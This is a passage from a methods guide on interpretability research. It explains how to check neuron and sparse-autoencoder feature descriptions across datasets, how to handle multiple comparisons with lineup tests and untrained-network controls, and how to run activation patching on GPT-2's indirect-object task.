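Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, attribute the illusion to reading only top examples, which can't show whether other inputs that fit the description also activate the unit. For neuron 221, a researcher could have collected every Quora question about a song and checked whether most had high activations. If most didn't, the researcher could have rejected "song titles" without a second dataset. This check takes less work than a new reading and would catch many bad descriptions. But it can't reveal a response to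 something the dataset doesn't contain, and Quora has few sentences about characters emptying their pockets. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using several datasets.

Even several datasets of real text can miss the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for artificial one-token inputs that activate a BERT neuron as strongly as possible. Across 924 neurons, these inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for each neuron's best real word. They see this as evidence that real words don't capture what a neuron encodes. However, the artificial inputs resemble no word, and BERT never receives anything like them in normal use, so a description that ignores them may still be good enough.

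Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) offer a more optimistic reply in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, which studies the older models GPT-2 and Pythia. They chose "next-token neurons", whose outgoing weights closely match one word in the vocabulary, and asked which attention heads activate them. They argue that such a neuron is more likely to behave consistently across contexts because its weights tie it to a particular prediction. They took their prompts from the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, including code, books and academic writing. For each of 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head, the top prompts came from at least two of these collections, and for 46 of the pairs they came from three or more.

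Neo and colleagues didn't compare descriptions written from separate collections. A pattern that shows up in both code and novels is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one source, but they concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. In a merged dataset, the collection with the highest activations can also crowd the others out of the list, as the 38% figure for BERT shows.

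### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from one collection of text, and a researcher then describes them from top examples that may come from another, so the choice of data matters at both steps. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations doesn't guarantee how its features will behave outside the training data.

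Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, gave an early demonstration using Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one autoencoder on the Pile and another, with identical settings, on a million chatbot conversations. Each explained about 81% of the variance in activations on its own kind of text and about 75% on the other's. They then tried to rebuild a direction that governs whether the model refuses harmful requests. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder to do better than a single feature from the chat one. An autoencoder trained on the *base* model's activations (before chat training) using chat text also rebuilt the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations using the Pile. The study covers one small model with one autoencoder per condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

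In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. A researcher who trains autoencoders on two datasets and finds a 30% overlap therefore can't attribute the other 70% to the difference in data.

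The data can affect this baseline too. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 after one-to-one matching. For Pythia 2.8B, two seeds shared 29% of their features when the training text came from the model itself, but only 13% when it came from FLAN, a set of instructions and answers unlike most of what Pythia had learned from. For Pythia 1.4B, the shares were 71% and 61%. In other models, ordinary web text gave about as high a share as the model's own text, and sometimes a higher one. The amount of data also matters. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), 5 million tokens are enough to recover much of the behaviour of an autoencoder trained on 500 million, but the features become reproducible only with more data.

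The strongest evidence that features carry over to other datasets comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). They trained autoencoders on five different distributions of text, using two large embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Any two of the autoencoders shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. They had predicted an overlap from a mathematical theory in which a model builds its activations from a fixed stock of features. If the number of features active at a time is set well, an autoencoder should recover the most common features in its training text first, and a larger autoencoder should recover more. Autoencoders trained on different texts should therefore share the features common in both.

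This theory predicts Kissane and colleagues' result. Harmful requests are rare in the Pile, so an autoencoder with 32,768 features gains little from using one for them. Researchers who need such features can train on text that contains them, or add a second autoencoder for the domain, as in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025). The 26% to 59% is hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, however, because the models, autoencoders and texts all differ.

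There is less evidence on whether the *description* of a fixed feature stays accurate on different text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which researchers kept descriptions based on chatbot conversations and checked them on other datasets. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the descriptions had a similar distribution on three datasets with very different content. But its features did better than those of an 8-billion-parameter model only on text close to the autoencoders' training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports a search for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some features did this across several domains, but the standard search method failed to find them.

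### Features of the data and features of the model

Reading a unit on more datasets may not help if they all share the same misleading structure. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that splitting up one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis is likely to yield features of the activations, not features of the model. Its researchers use "features of the model" to mean those that structure the model's own computation. Activations are transformed inputs, so they carry much of the inputs' statistical structure whether or not the model uses it.

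In one example, a network takes two numbers, x and y, and computes something from them as if they were unrelated. In the data, however, every pair (x, y) happens to lie on a complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may think it important, although no computation in the network depends on it. A second dataset with the same curve would seem to confirm this mistaken reading.

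Another example is a model that represents red and blue squares and circles. Later layers read the colour and the shape separately, so the model's own features are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". A sparse autoencoder with four features could learn these, with two active for each object, or it could learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", with one active for each object. The penalty is lower for the combinations. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty for the separate features is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ per object. A red square is then a vector of length √2, so the penalty for one combined feature is about 1.41λ. Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, and it is impossible to tell from the activations alone which one later layers use.

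Intervention can help distinguish features of the data from features of the model, though it works less well for the coloured shapes. If a feature reflects only a pattern in the inputs that the model doesn't use, changing it should not affect the output, as with the music unit whose outgoing weight was 0. But setting "red square" to zero removes both the colour and the shape, so the output changes and the combined feature passes the test. The experimenter has to change the colour alone and check that the outputs that depend on shape stay the same, which requires already suspecting that colour and shape are separate.

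Researchers have also trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), these autoencoders learned features that had little in common, on average, with those learned by autoencoders trained only to rebuild activations. But two output-trained autoencoders with different seeds also learned quite different features from each other, so training for the output evidently doesn't single out one correct set.

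Apollo's researchers accept that their argument isn't conclusive. The overlaps Peng and colleagues found are some evidence against it, since a feature that recurs in several kinds of text is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. But such a feature could still be a general regularity of language that the model encodes and never uses.

### How to carry out a second reading

A description should be checked on at least two datasets. In the word-count test, about two thirds of the apparent trends disappeared on the second dataset, more than half of the remainder on the third, and half of what was left on the fourth. Because the losses hadn't levelled off by the fourth, no number of datasets makes a description safe. Three is a practical choice: the dataset that suggested the description, one of a clearly different kind, and a broad collection close to the model's training data, which is the kind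 Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using from the start.

The second dataset should come from a different source than the first. Another random sample of Quora questions guards against a chance result, but it shares every peculiarity of Quora. If a simple classifier can't distinguish two datasets by their activations, they are probably too similar. They can also be too different. For example, a dataset that never mentions songs can't be used to test a description about songs.

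The researcher should write down the description before opening the second dataset, and mix the unit's top examples with random sets so that readers don't know which is which. The researcher should also record the unit's highest activation in each dataset. If it is 9 on Quora and 3 on Wikipedia, the Wikipedia examples come from the unit's weaker range and should be compared with Quora questions that also have activations near 3.

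When the readings disagree, the most useful step is to look for each dataset's pattern in the other dataset. For neuron 221, that means collecting Wikipedia sentences about songs and Quora questions about dated events, regardless of how strongly they activate the neuron. The table shows the possible results for songs.

| Activation on sentences about songs, compared with other sentences in the same dataset | What the researcher can write |
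|---|---|
| Higher on Quora, on Wikipedia and in novels | "Responds to songs", with the names of the three datasets |
| Higher on Quora only | "Responds to songs in Quora questions" |
| No higher even on Quora, once the researcher includes every question about a song | The description is wrong, and the top ten were probably neighbours or outliers |
| Too few sentences about songs in the other datasets | Nothing yet about those datasets; the researcher should find or write more examples |

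A unit whose readings conflict may still be meaningful and used by the network. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a feature whose descriptions were specific when all the examples came from one context and vague when they came from several. When the researchers forced the activations of such features to new values, the model mentioned the specific concepts in its text. They think these features may track whatever the current context is about, in which case a description that changes with the text is correct. Someone who had compared only the written descriptions would probably have discarded the feature.

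## Comparing the pattern with random controls

Someone who looks at thousands of units will find some striking ones even if none of them means anything. Suppose a researcher tests each of 10,000 units for a correlation between its activation and whether a text mentions music. A unit passes if its p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong when unit and topic are unrelated, is below 0.05. If no unit has anything to do with music, about 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 will still pass. If 100 units really do respond to music and all of them pass, the other 9,900 will add about 495 false positives, so about 83% of the units that pass will have done so by chance. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*.

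The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false positives at 5% or less but misses many units whose correlations are real but weak. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and keeps the units with the k smallest p-values.

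With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.3, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Only the first would pass with a Bonferroni correction, and the first four would pass with no correction.

Reading top-activating examples is a looser search, because the reader doesn't choose a topic in advance and will accept any pattern. In the BERT study, both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets of random sentences. At that rate, about 1,400 of 10,000 meaningless units would seem to show a pattern. The reader also has no p-values to correct and rarely counts the units they scrolled past.

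### How many insights are false

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people see patterns that aren't there. Participants explored artificial datasets with a visualisation tool and reported their insights. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which relationships were real. Over 60% of the reported insights were false. That figure depends on the number of real relationships in the data, so it isn't an error rate for people who browse neurons.

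Zgraggen and colleagues also compared ways of checking the insights afterwards. A statistical correction that counted every visual comparison a person had made, including those that led to no insight, did about as well as testing the insights on a separate dataset. A researcher applying such a correction to units therefore needs a record of every unit they looked at.

In a crowd-sourced experiment that rewarded cautious decisions, *Odds and insights* found that some displays of the data's uncertainty led participants to make fewer false discoveries than they would have with no correction for multiple comparisons. Participants still did worse than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

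Browsing is still useful. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, describe exploration and confirmation as different but equally valuable. Exploration doesn't need the written hypothesis or fresh data that confirmation requires. Browsing becomes a problem when researchers present what they found as if they had predicted it.

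### The lineup test

The lineup test uses a viewer's judgement to give a p-value for a pattern in a plot. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure. The experimenter hides the real plot at a random position among 19 plots of random data, and a viewer who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern, the viewer has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of picking the real plot. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) had introduced the underlying idea that the plot replaces the test statistic and the viewer's judgement replaces the test.

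More viewers give a more precise result. If K viewers look and k of them pick the real plot, the p-value is the probability of k or more lucky picks out of K at 1/20 each. For two out of five, that is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.023.

The formula assumes that the viewers choose independently, but viewers who see the same 20 panels may all choose the same odd one. Giving each viewer new random plots reduces this problem.

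Wickham and colleagues add that neither the viewer nor the person showing the plots should know which one is real. Researchers can test themselves, but only the first time they see the data. If nobody picks the real plot, it may still contain a pattern.

They also describe a training exercise, the Rorschach, in which an analyst looks at plots of random data and says what they see. Their example is nine histograms of simulated data, presented as the accuracy of 500 people on nine tasks. Every level of accuracy was equally likely in the simulation, but accuracy seems to peak around 70% in one task, and very few people score between 20% and 30% in another. An interpretability researcher could do the same exercise with sets of random passages before reading any real ones.

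### A lineup for top-activating examples

For a unit in a language model, each panel would be a list of ten passages. One panel holds the unit's top ten passages, the other 19 hold decoys, and the viewer picks the panel with the clearest common theme. All the passages should come from the same dataset, have the same length and use the same shading. Otherwise, the viewer may pick the real panel because of its format.

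The result depends heavily on the decoys. For example, the top Quora questions for neuron 221 in BERT are about songs. If the decoys are random Quora questions, most viewers would probably find the neuron's panel easily. If each decoy is the top ten questions for a random direction in the same layer, they probably wouldn't, since annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. The neuron could therefore pass the first lineup, which would show that its top examples have more in common than random questions do, but fail the second, which tests whether its theme is unusually clear for a direction in that layer.

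Multiple comparisons affect lineups too. A researcher who runs one lineup with one viewer for each of 200 units should expect about ten units to pass by chance. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. If two viewers both pick the real panel, the p-value is 0.05² = 0.0025, which is too high. If three do, it is 0.05³ = 0.000125, which is low enough. Each unit therefore needs at least three viewers, all of whom pick correctly.

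If the researcher chose a unit because it looked like the clearest of 10,000, comparing it with 19 random directions is unfair, because the clearest of 10,000 examples of anything will usually look clearer than 19 unselected ones. To make the test fair, each decoy should also be the clearest of 10,000 random directions, which is feasible only if a program selects them.

A lineup can also test a written description. The viewer reads a description, such as "songs", and picks the panel that fits it best. The panels must show new passages, since a description will fit the passages it was written from.

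### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for multiple comparisons.

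*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a neural network. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. In every layer, they tested whether each principal component correlated with the review's sentiment, and some did at p < 0.05. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, to show the results of an uncorrected analysis, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction.

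A probe trained on the same untrained network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and a correction may not remove that kind of result. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "awful" different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with which reviews. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes comparing a trained network with untrained copies of itself. The researcher chooses a measure T, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network and for B copies with random weights. The p-value is

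p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. The test is valid for any number of copies, but that number limits how small the p-value can get. With 20 copies, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this with 100 copies of BERT. On 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing. However, the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer, although the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers still did better than those on the random copies. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have greatly overstated what training contributed.

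The film-review demonstration combines two of the four kinds of failure that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes:

- *Estimation error* is variation between random seeds, datasets or settings, and includes missing corrections for multiple comparisons.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the allowed type fits the network badly. A one-word description of a unit that responds to both snow and dogs is an example.
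- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Claim mismatch* means that a researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for instance by reporting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept.

Omitting the correction is an estimation error, and treating the probe's success as evidence that the network learned sentiment would be a claim mismatch. Standard statistics can address the estimation error, and random networks can address much of the claim mismatch, but neither resolves the problem that many explanations can fit one network. The proposal isn't meant for exploratory work, so a researcher who is only looking for ideas doesn't need 100 untrained models.

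### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features can also score well when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and two versions with random weights on the same scale as the trained ones. One version kept the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input), and the other randomised them too. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

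For each autoencoder, a large language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the tokens marked in a set of passages activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

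The noise control suggests why the random networks did so well. Even with random embeddings, "the" has the same embedding wherever it appears, so a feature can learn to detect it, and "the word *the*" is an easy description to write and check. In the noise control, "the" has a different embedding each time, so a feature has nothing consistent to detect.

Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely a feature's activation is spread across different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i in its top examples, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A feature active only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the random networks, it was generally lower, and the features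 didn't become more complex in later layers. The description scores didn't reflect this difference because they measure how well a description predicts activation, however trivial the description is. High entropy isn't enough to show that features are abstract, though, since the noise control also had high entropy without any abstract features.

The result shows that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation. It doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained networks, a reading that Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. They also cite a 2023 study of one-layer transformers, in which description scores distinguished trained from random networks well, and a 2024 study of chess models, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

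Similarly, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions scored almost as well when some of the autoencoder's own weights stayed at or near their random starting values as when the whole autoencoder was trained.

### What each control can rule out

These controls are not interchangeable. A unit can pass one and fail another, so the choice should follow from the claim.

| Control | What the researcher changes | Question | If the control does as well as the real analysis |
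|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | New noise replaces each token's embedding | Does the method give good results even without consistent input? | The method produces patterns by itself |
| Random directions | Random weights replace the unit's own | Is this unit clearer than an arbitrary direction in the same layer? | The pattern isn't special to the unit |
| Shuffled labels | Labels such as "positive" move to random inputs | Could a probe do this well if activations and labels were unrelated? | Chance or overfitting explains the result |
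| Reinitialised layers | Some layers get random weights, and the embeddings stay | Do these layers add anything to what they receive? | The information was there before these layers |
| Untrained network | All weights become random | Does the result depend on training? | The inputs and the architecture are enough |

One objection to the last two controls is that a random network passes on much of the structure in its inputs. Heap and colleagues show this for a simple case in which an input x is a sum of a few active directions plus noise, x = Dz + ε, where most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z + Wε. This changes the directions but not which ones are active, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply, and in experiments with small random networks, the outputs were sometimes easier to describe with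 few active directions than the inputs were. Random layers may therefore also add such structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or adding structure matters more in transformers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes trained to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and after they had passed through random layers, the last layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the final layers. The random baseline shows that most of the geographic information the probes found was already in the embeddings, whereas a comparison with guessing would make it look as if the layers had built it all up. Because the embeddings are themselves trained, this control doesn't show that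 the information is independent of training.

The baseline therefore measures what the trained layers add. Even if they add nothing, the information may still be present, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out about parts of speech in the layers that failed its test. Researchers should also report how they randomised the weights, because the method can affect the comparison. In Heap and colleagues' study, networks with random weights on the same scale as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the same model did before training.

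A trained network may also depend on information that any random network would pass along. If a film-review classifier relies on the word "awful", a unit that detects "awful" could look the same in the trained and untrained versions, so that no comparison between them would show a difference. Setting that unit to zero in the trained classifier could still change its prediction.

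## Running an ablation or an activation patch

Two guides cover most of the choices in a patching experiment. Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much the results depend on those choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) collected practical advice in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Most of the advice still holds, although work from 2026 questions what an ablation measures. Many examples in both guides come from a task called indirect object identification, which can also illustrate the whole procedure.

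### The task and the predicted effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

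The first step is to write down the predicted effect. For example, a researcher might write, "Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) copies the right name to the output. Replacing its output at the last token will therefore lower the score for 'Mary' minus the score for 'John' by at least 1 on average, and by more than the same replacement in other heads of that layer." The threshold of 1 is invented for this example.

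A researcher who has no prediction yet can start with exploratory patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as a sweep through components, one at a time, to find which might belong to the *circuit*, the set of components responsible for a behaviour. Confirmatory patching usually changes many components at once to check whether a proposed circuit is enough for the task. Candidates from a sweep need testing on new prompts, because a sweep over 144 heads is another case of multiple comparisons.

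### Two prompts that differ in one property

A patch can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the other is "The Louvre is in", patching finds components that deal with the landmark. If the second prompt is instead an Italian translation of the first, patching finds where the model stores the language. A patch between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden would miss any component that establishes that the answer is a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country.

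For the names task, a small edit to the second prompt can change what the experiment tests. The table starts from "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary".

| Names in the second prompt, in order | Right answer | What differs from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The right name and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | The right name, but not its position |
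| Mary, John, John | Mary | The position of the right name, but not the name |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All the names, and whether one is repeated |

The third row can produce an answer that is wrong for both prompts. The model has to avoid the first name in the first prompt, where the repeated name comes first, and the second name in the second prompt. If the experimenter patches only this position signal from the second prompt into the first, the model avoids "Mary" and answers "John".

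The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow variations for exploration, since they show what each component tracks. Confirming a proposed circuit requires a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### The unit and the position

Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running total at each token, called the *residual stream*. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching this total first, one layer and token at a time, then patching single layers, heads or neurons. *PatchLens* (2026) describes research practice as a sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs rather than a single patch. The position matters because information moves between tokens. The second "John" shows which name is repeated, but the model makes its prediction at the last token, so a patch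 at "John" may have no effect in layers after the information has moved to a later token.

An ordinary patch also changes everything computed later from the patched component. *Path patching* lets the change reach only a chosen target. Wang and colleagues used it to find heads that affect the scores directly, without going through other heads. They took replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token greatly reduced the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

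They then looked at the attention maps. From the last token, the first three heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.59, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them *name movers*. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the *negative name movers*, look the same on an attention map but lower the score of the name they attend to. The maps could therefore suggest that a head handles names, but not whether it helps.

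Two further checks supported the copying hypothesis. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also passed each name through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

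Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary". Path patching pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend mainly to the second "John". When they patched all four, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

These four heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The researchers replaced the earlier heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the position information was different. This reduced the score difference at least 88% as much as patching the four later heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that reduction. The earlier heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it is.

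This account predicts that the model will make more errors when both names are repeated. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control that added a mention of "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

### The replacement value

The easiest ablation sets a component to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average value as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences that had the same grammatical template but three unrelated names. These averages keep the information that a name belongs in this place but remove the information about which name is repeated. Averaging over the task's own sentences would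 have been worse, because they all repeat a name and the average would have kept that fact.

Resampling replaces an activation with its value from another input, so the replacement is a value the network really produces. If the second prompt is carefully built, the experimenter also knows what information the replacement changes. For these reasons, Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer paired prompts to zero or average values. A single draw can be unrepresentative, so the experimenter needs several.

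Some earlier studies corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing a name or landmark with a similar one. When they looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with replaced tokens. They don't claim the noise result is an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, the replaced tokens gave the sharper peak.

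Zhang and Nanda found a more worrying result on the names task, where head 0.10 appeared to harm performance when they added noise. The head normally helps the model by attending from the second "John" to the first. Its usual pattern had largely disappeared from the attention maps, probably because the noise had broken the head's input. They therefore recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise.

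### Which run receives the patch

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest *clean* and the other one *corrupted*. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run, or *noising*, tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run, or *denoising*, tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The two can give opposite answers. Suppose the behaviour depends on two components, A and B:

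| How the behaviour depends on A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Does not restore it |
| Either A or B is enough | Does not break it | Restores it |

It is usually worth running both, because denoising alone will miss A in the first case and noising alone will miss it in the second.

Calling a late component "sufficient" after denoising it also means only that its clean value is enough for the layers after it. The result shows little about how the network arrived at that value. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head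 is just as necessary, because the neuron's clean value already includes the result of the head's copying.

### The metric

GPT-2 Small's performance on the names task depends on how one measures it. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because the model's top prediction can also be a token other than the two names.

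The logit difference ignores those other tokens and compares only the two names. On this task it averages about 3.5, which means odds of e^3.5, or about 33 to 1, in favour of the right name. Makelov and colleagues report the effect of a patch as the *fractional logit difference decrease*:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it).

Suppose a patch leaves a difference of 1.0. The decrease is 1 − 1.0/3.5, or 71%, and the odds are now about 2.7 to 1. The model still prefers "Mary", so a measure that only counted changed answers would show no effect. A decrease of 0% means the patch left the difference unchanged, 100% means the two names are equally likely, and anything above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name. A negative value means the patch strengthened the preference for the correct name.

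Stating the denominator is important because the same result can be reported as 71% or 36%. Zhang and Nanda divide by the distance between the clean and corrupted runs. If the corrupted run has a difference of −3.5, that distance is 7, and the illustrative patch has covered 2.5/7, or 36%, of it.

Probabilities distort the size of effects. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, the illustrative patch would lower the probability of "Mary" from 97% to 73%, a fall of 24 points. A second patch that lowered the logit difference by the same 2.5, from 1.0 to −1.5, would lower the probability from 73% to 18%, a fall of 55 points. The second patch would look more than twice as important only because it started from a smaller logit difference.

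The choice of metric also affects which heads a sweep finds. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over heads. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing tokens, they detected one of the two negative name movers using probability and both using logit difference. The right answer already has a low probability in the corrupted run, so patching in a harmful head can't lower it much. They found no more than one of the three name movers with either metric, which suggests that a simple sweep of patches is not enough to recover a circuit.

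Logit difference doesn't distinguish a fall in the score of "Mary" from a rise in the score of "John", and a patch that only damages the model tends to bring the two scores closer together. A patch that destroyed all information about names, for example, would have an FLDD of about 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two scores separately and computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run.

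### Random units and individual examples

A large effect from patching one unit means little if patching most other units in the same layer would have a large effect too. The experimenter should therefore also patch comparison units from that layer, at the same position and with the same kind of replacement. Their activations should differ between the two prompts by about as much as the chosen unit's, since a bigger change in activation can by itself cause a bigger effect.

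Head 9.9 shares its layer with only 11 other heads, so even if it has the largest effect of all 12, the p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, so an experimenter testing one neuron can draw 99 others for comparison and get a p-value as low as 1/100. The two-standard-deviation rule is only a way to screen candidates, because if the effects of 144 irrelevant heads followed a normal distribution, six or seven would pass it.

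The last step is to report what happened on each example. Suppose a patch lowers the logit difference by 3 on 60 prompts and raises it by 2 on the other 40. The average is a fall of 1, the same as if the patch had lowered the logit difference by 1 on every prompt. But the patch had opposite effects on the two groups, and a description of the unit based on the average would get the direction of the effect wrong for 40% of the prompts.

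*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two cases where its author ran into this problem. In the first, a sparse-autoencoder feature seemed important for the names task as a whole, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. The second involved a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers one way. The average answer moved smoothly in the intended direction with stronger steering, but a significant fraction of the examples moved the opposite way.

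A patch can have a large average FLDD and still leave many of the model's answers unchanged. Makelov and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at the last token after layer 8, between prompts that differed only in the position of the names. The average FLDD was 123.6%, but the model predicted the wrong name in only 54.8% of the patched runs. Because FLDD is a ratio, a few prompts with small logit differences before patching can also dominate the average. A prompt whose logit difference falls from 0.1 to −0.9 has an FLDD of 1,000%.

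The note on population statistics recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. It is even better to plot one point per prompt and count the prompts whose results moved against the prediction. The researcher can then look for what those prompts share, such as a template or a name order. Any explanation found this way needs a test on new prompts.

### When an ablation has too little effect

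When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads in the last layers, which had previously contributed little, now raised the score of the correct name. The researchers called the eight strongest of these *backup name movers*.

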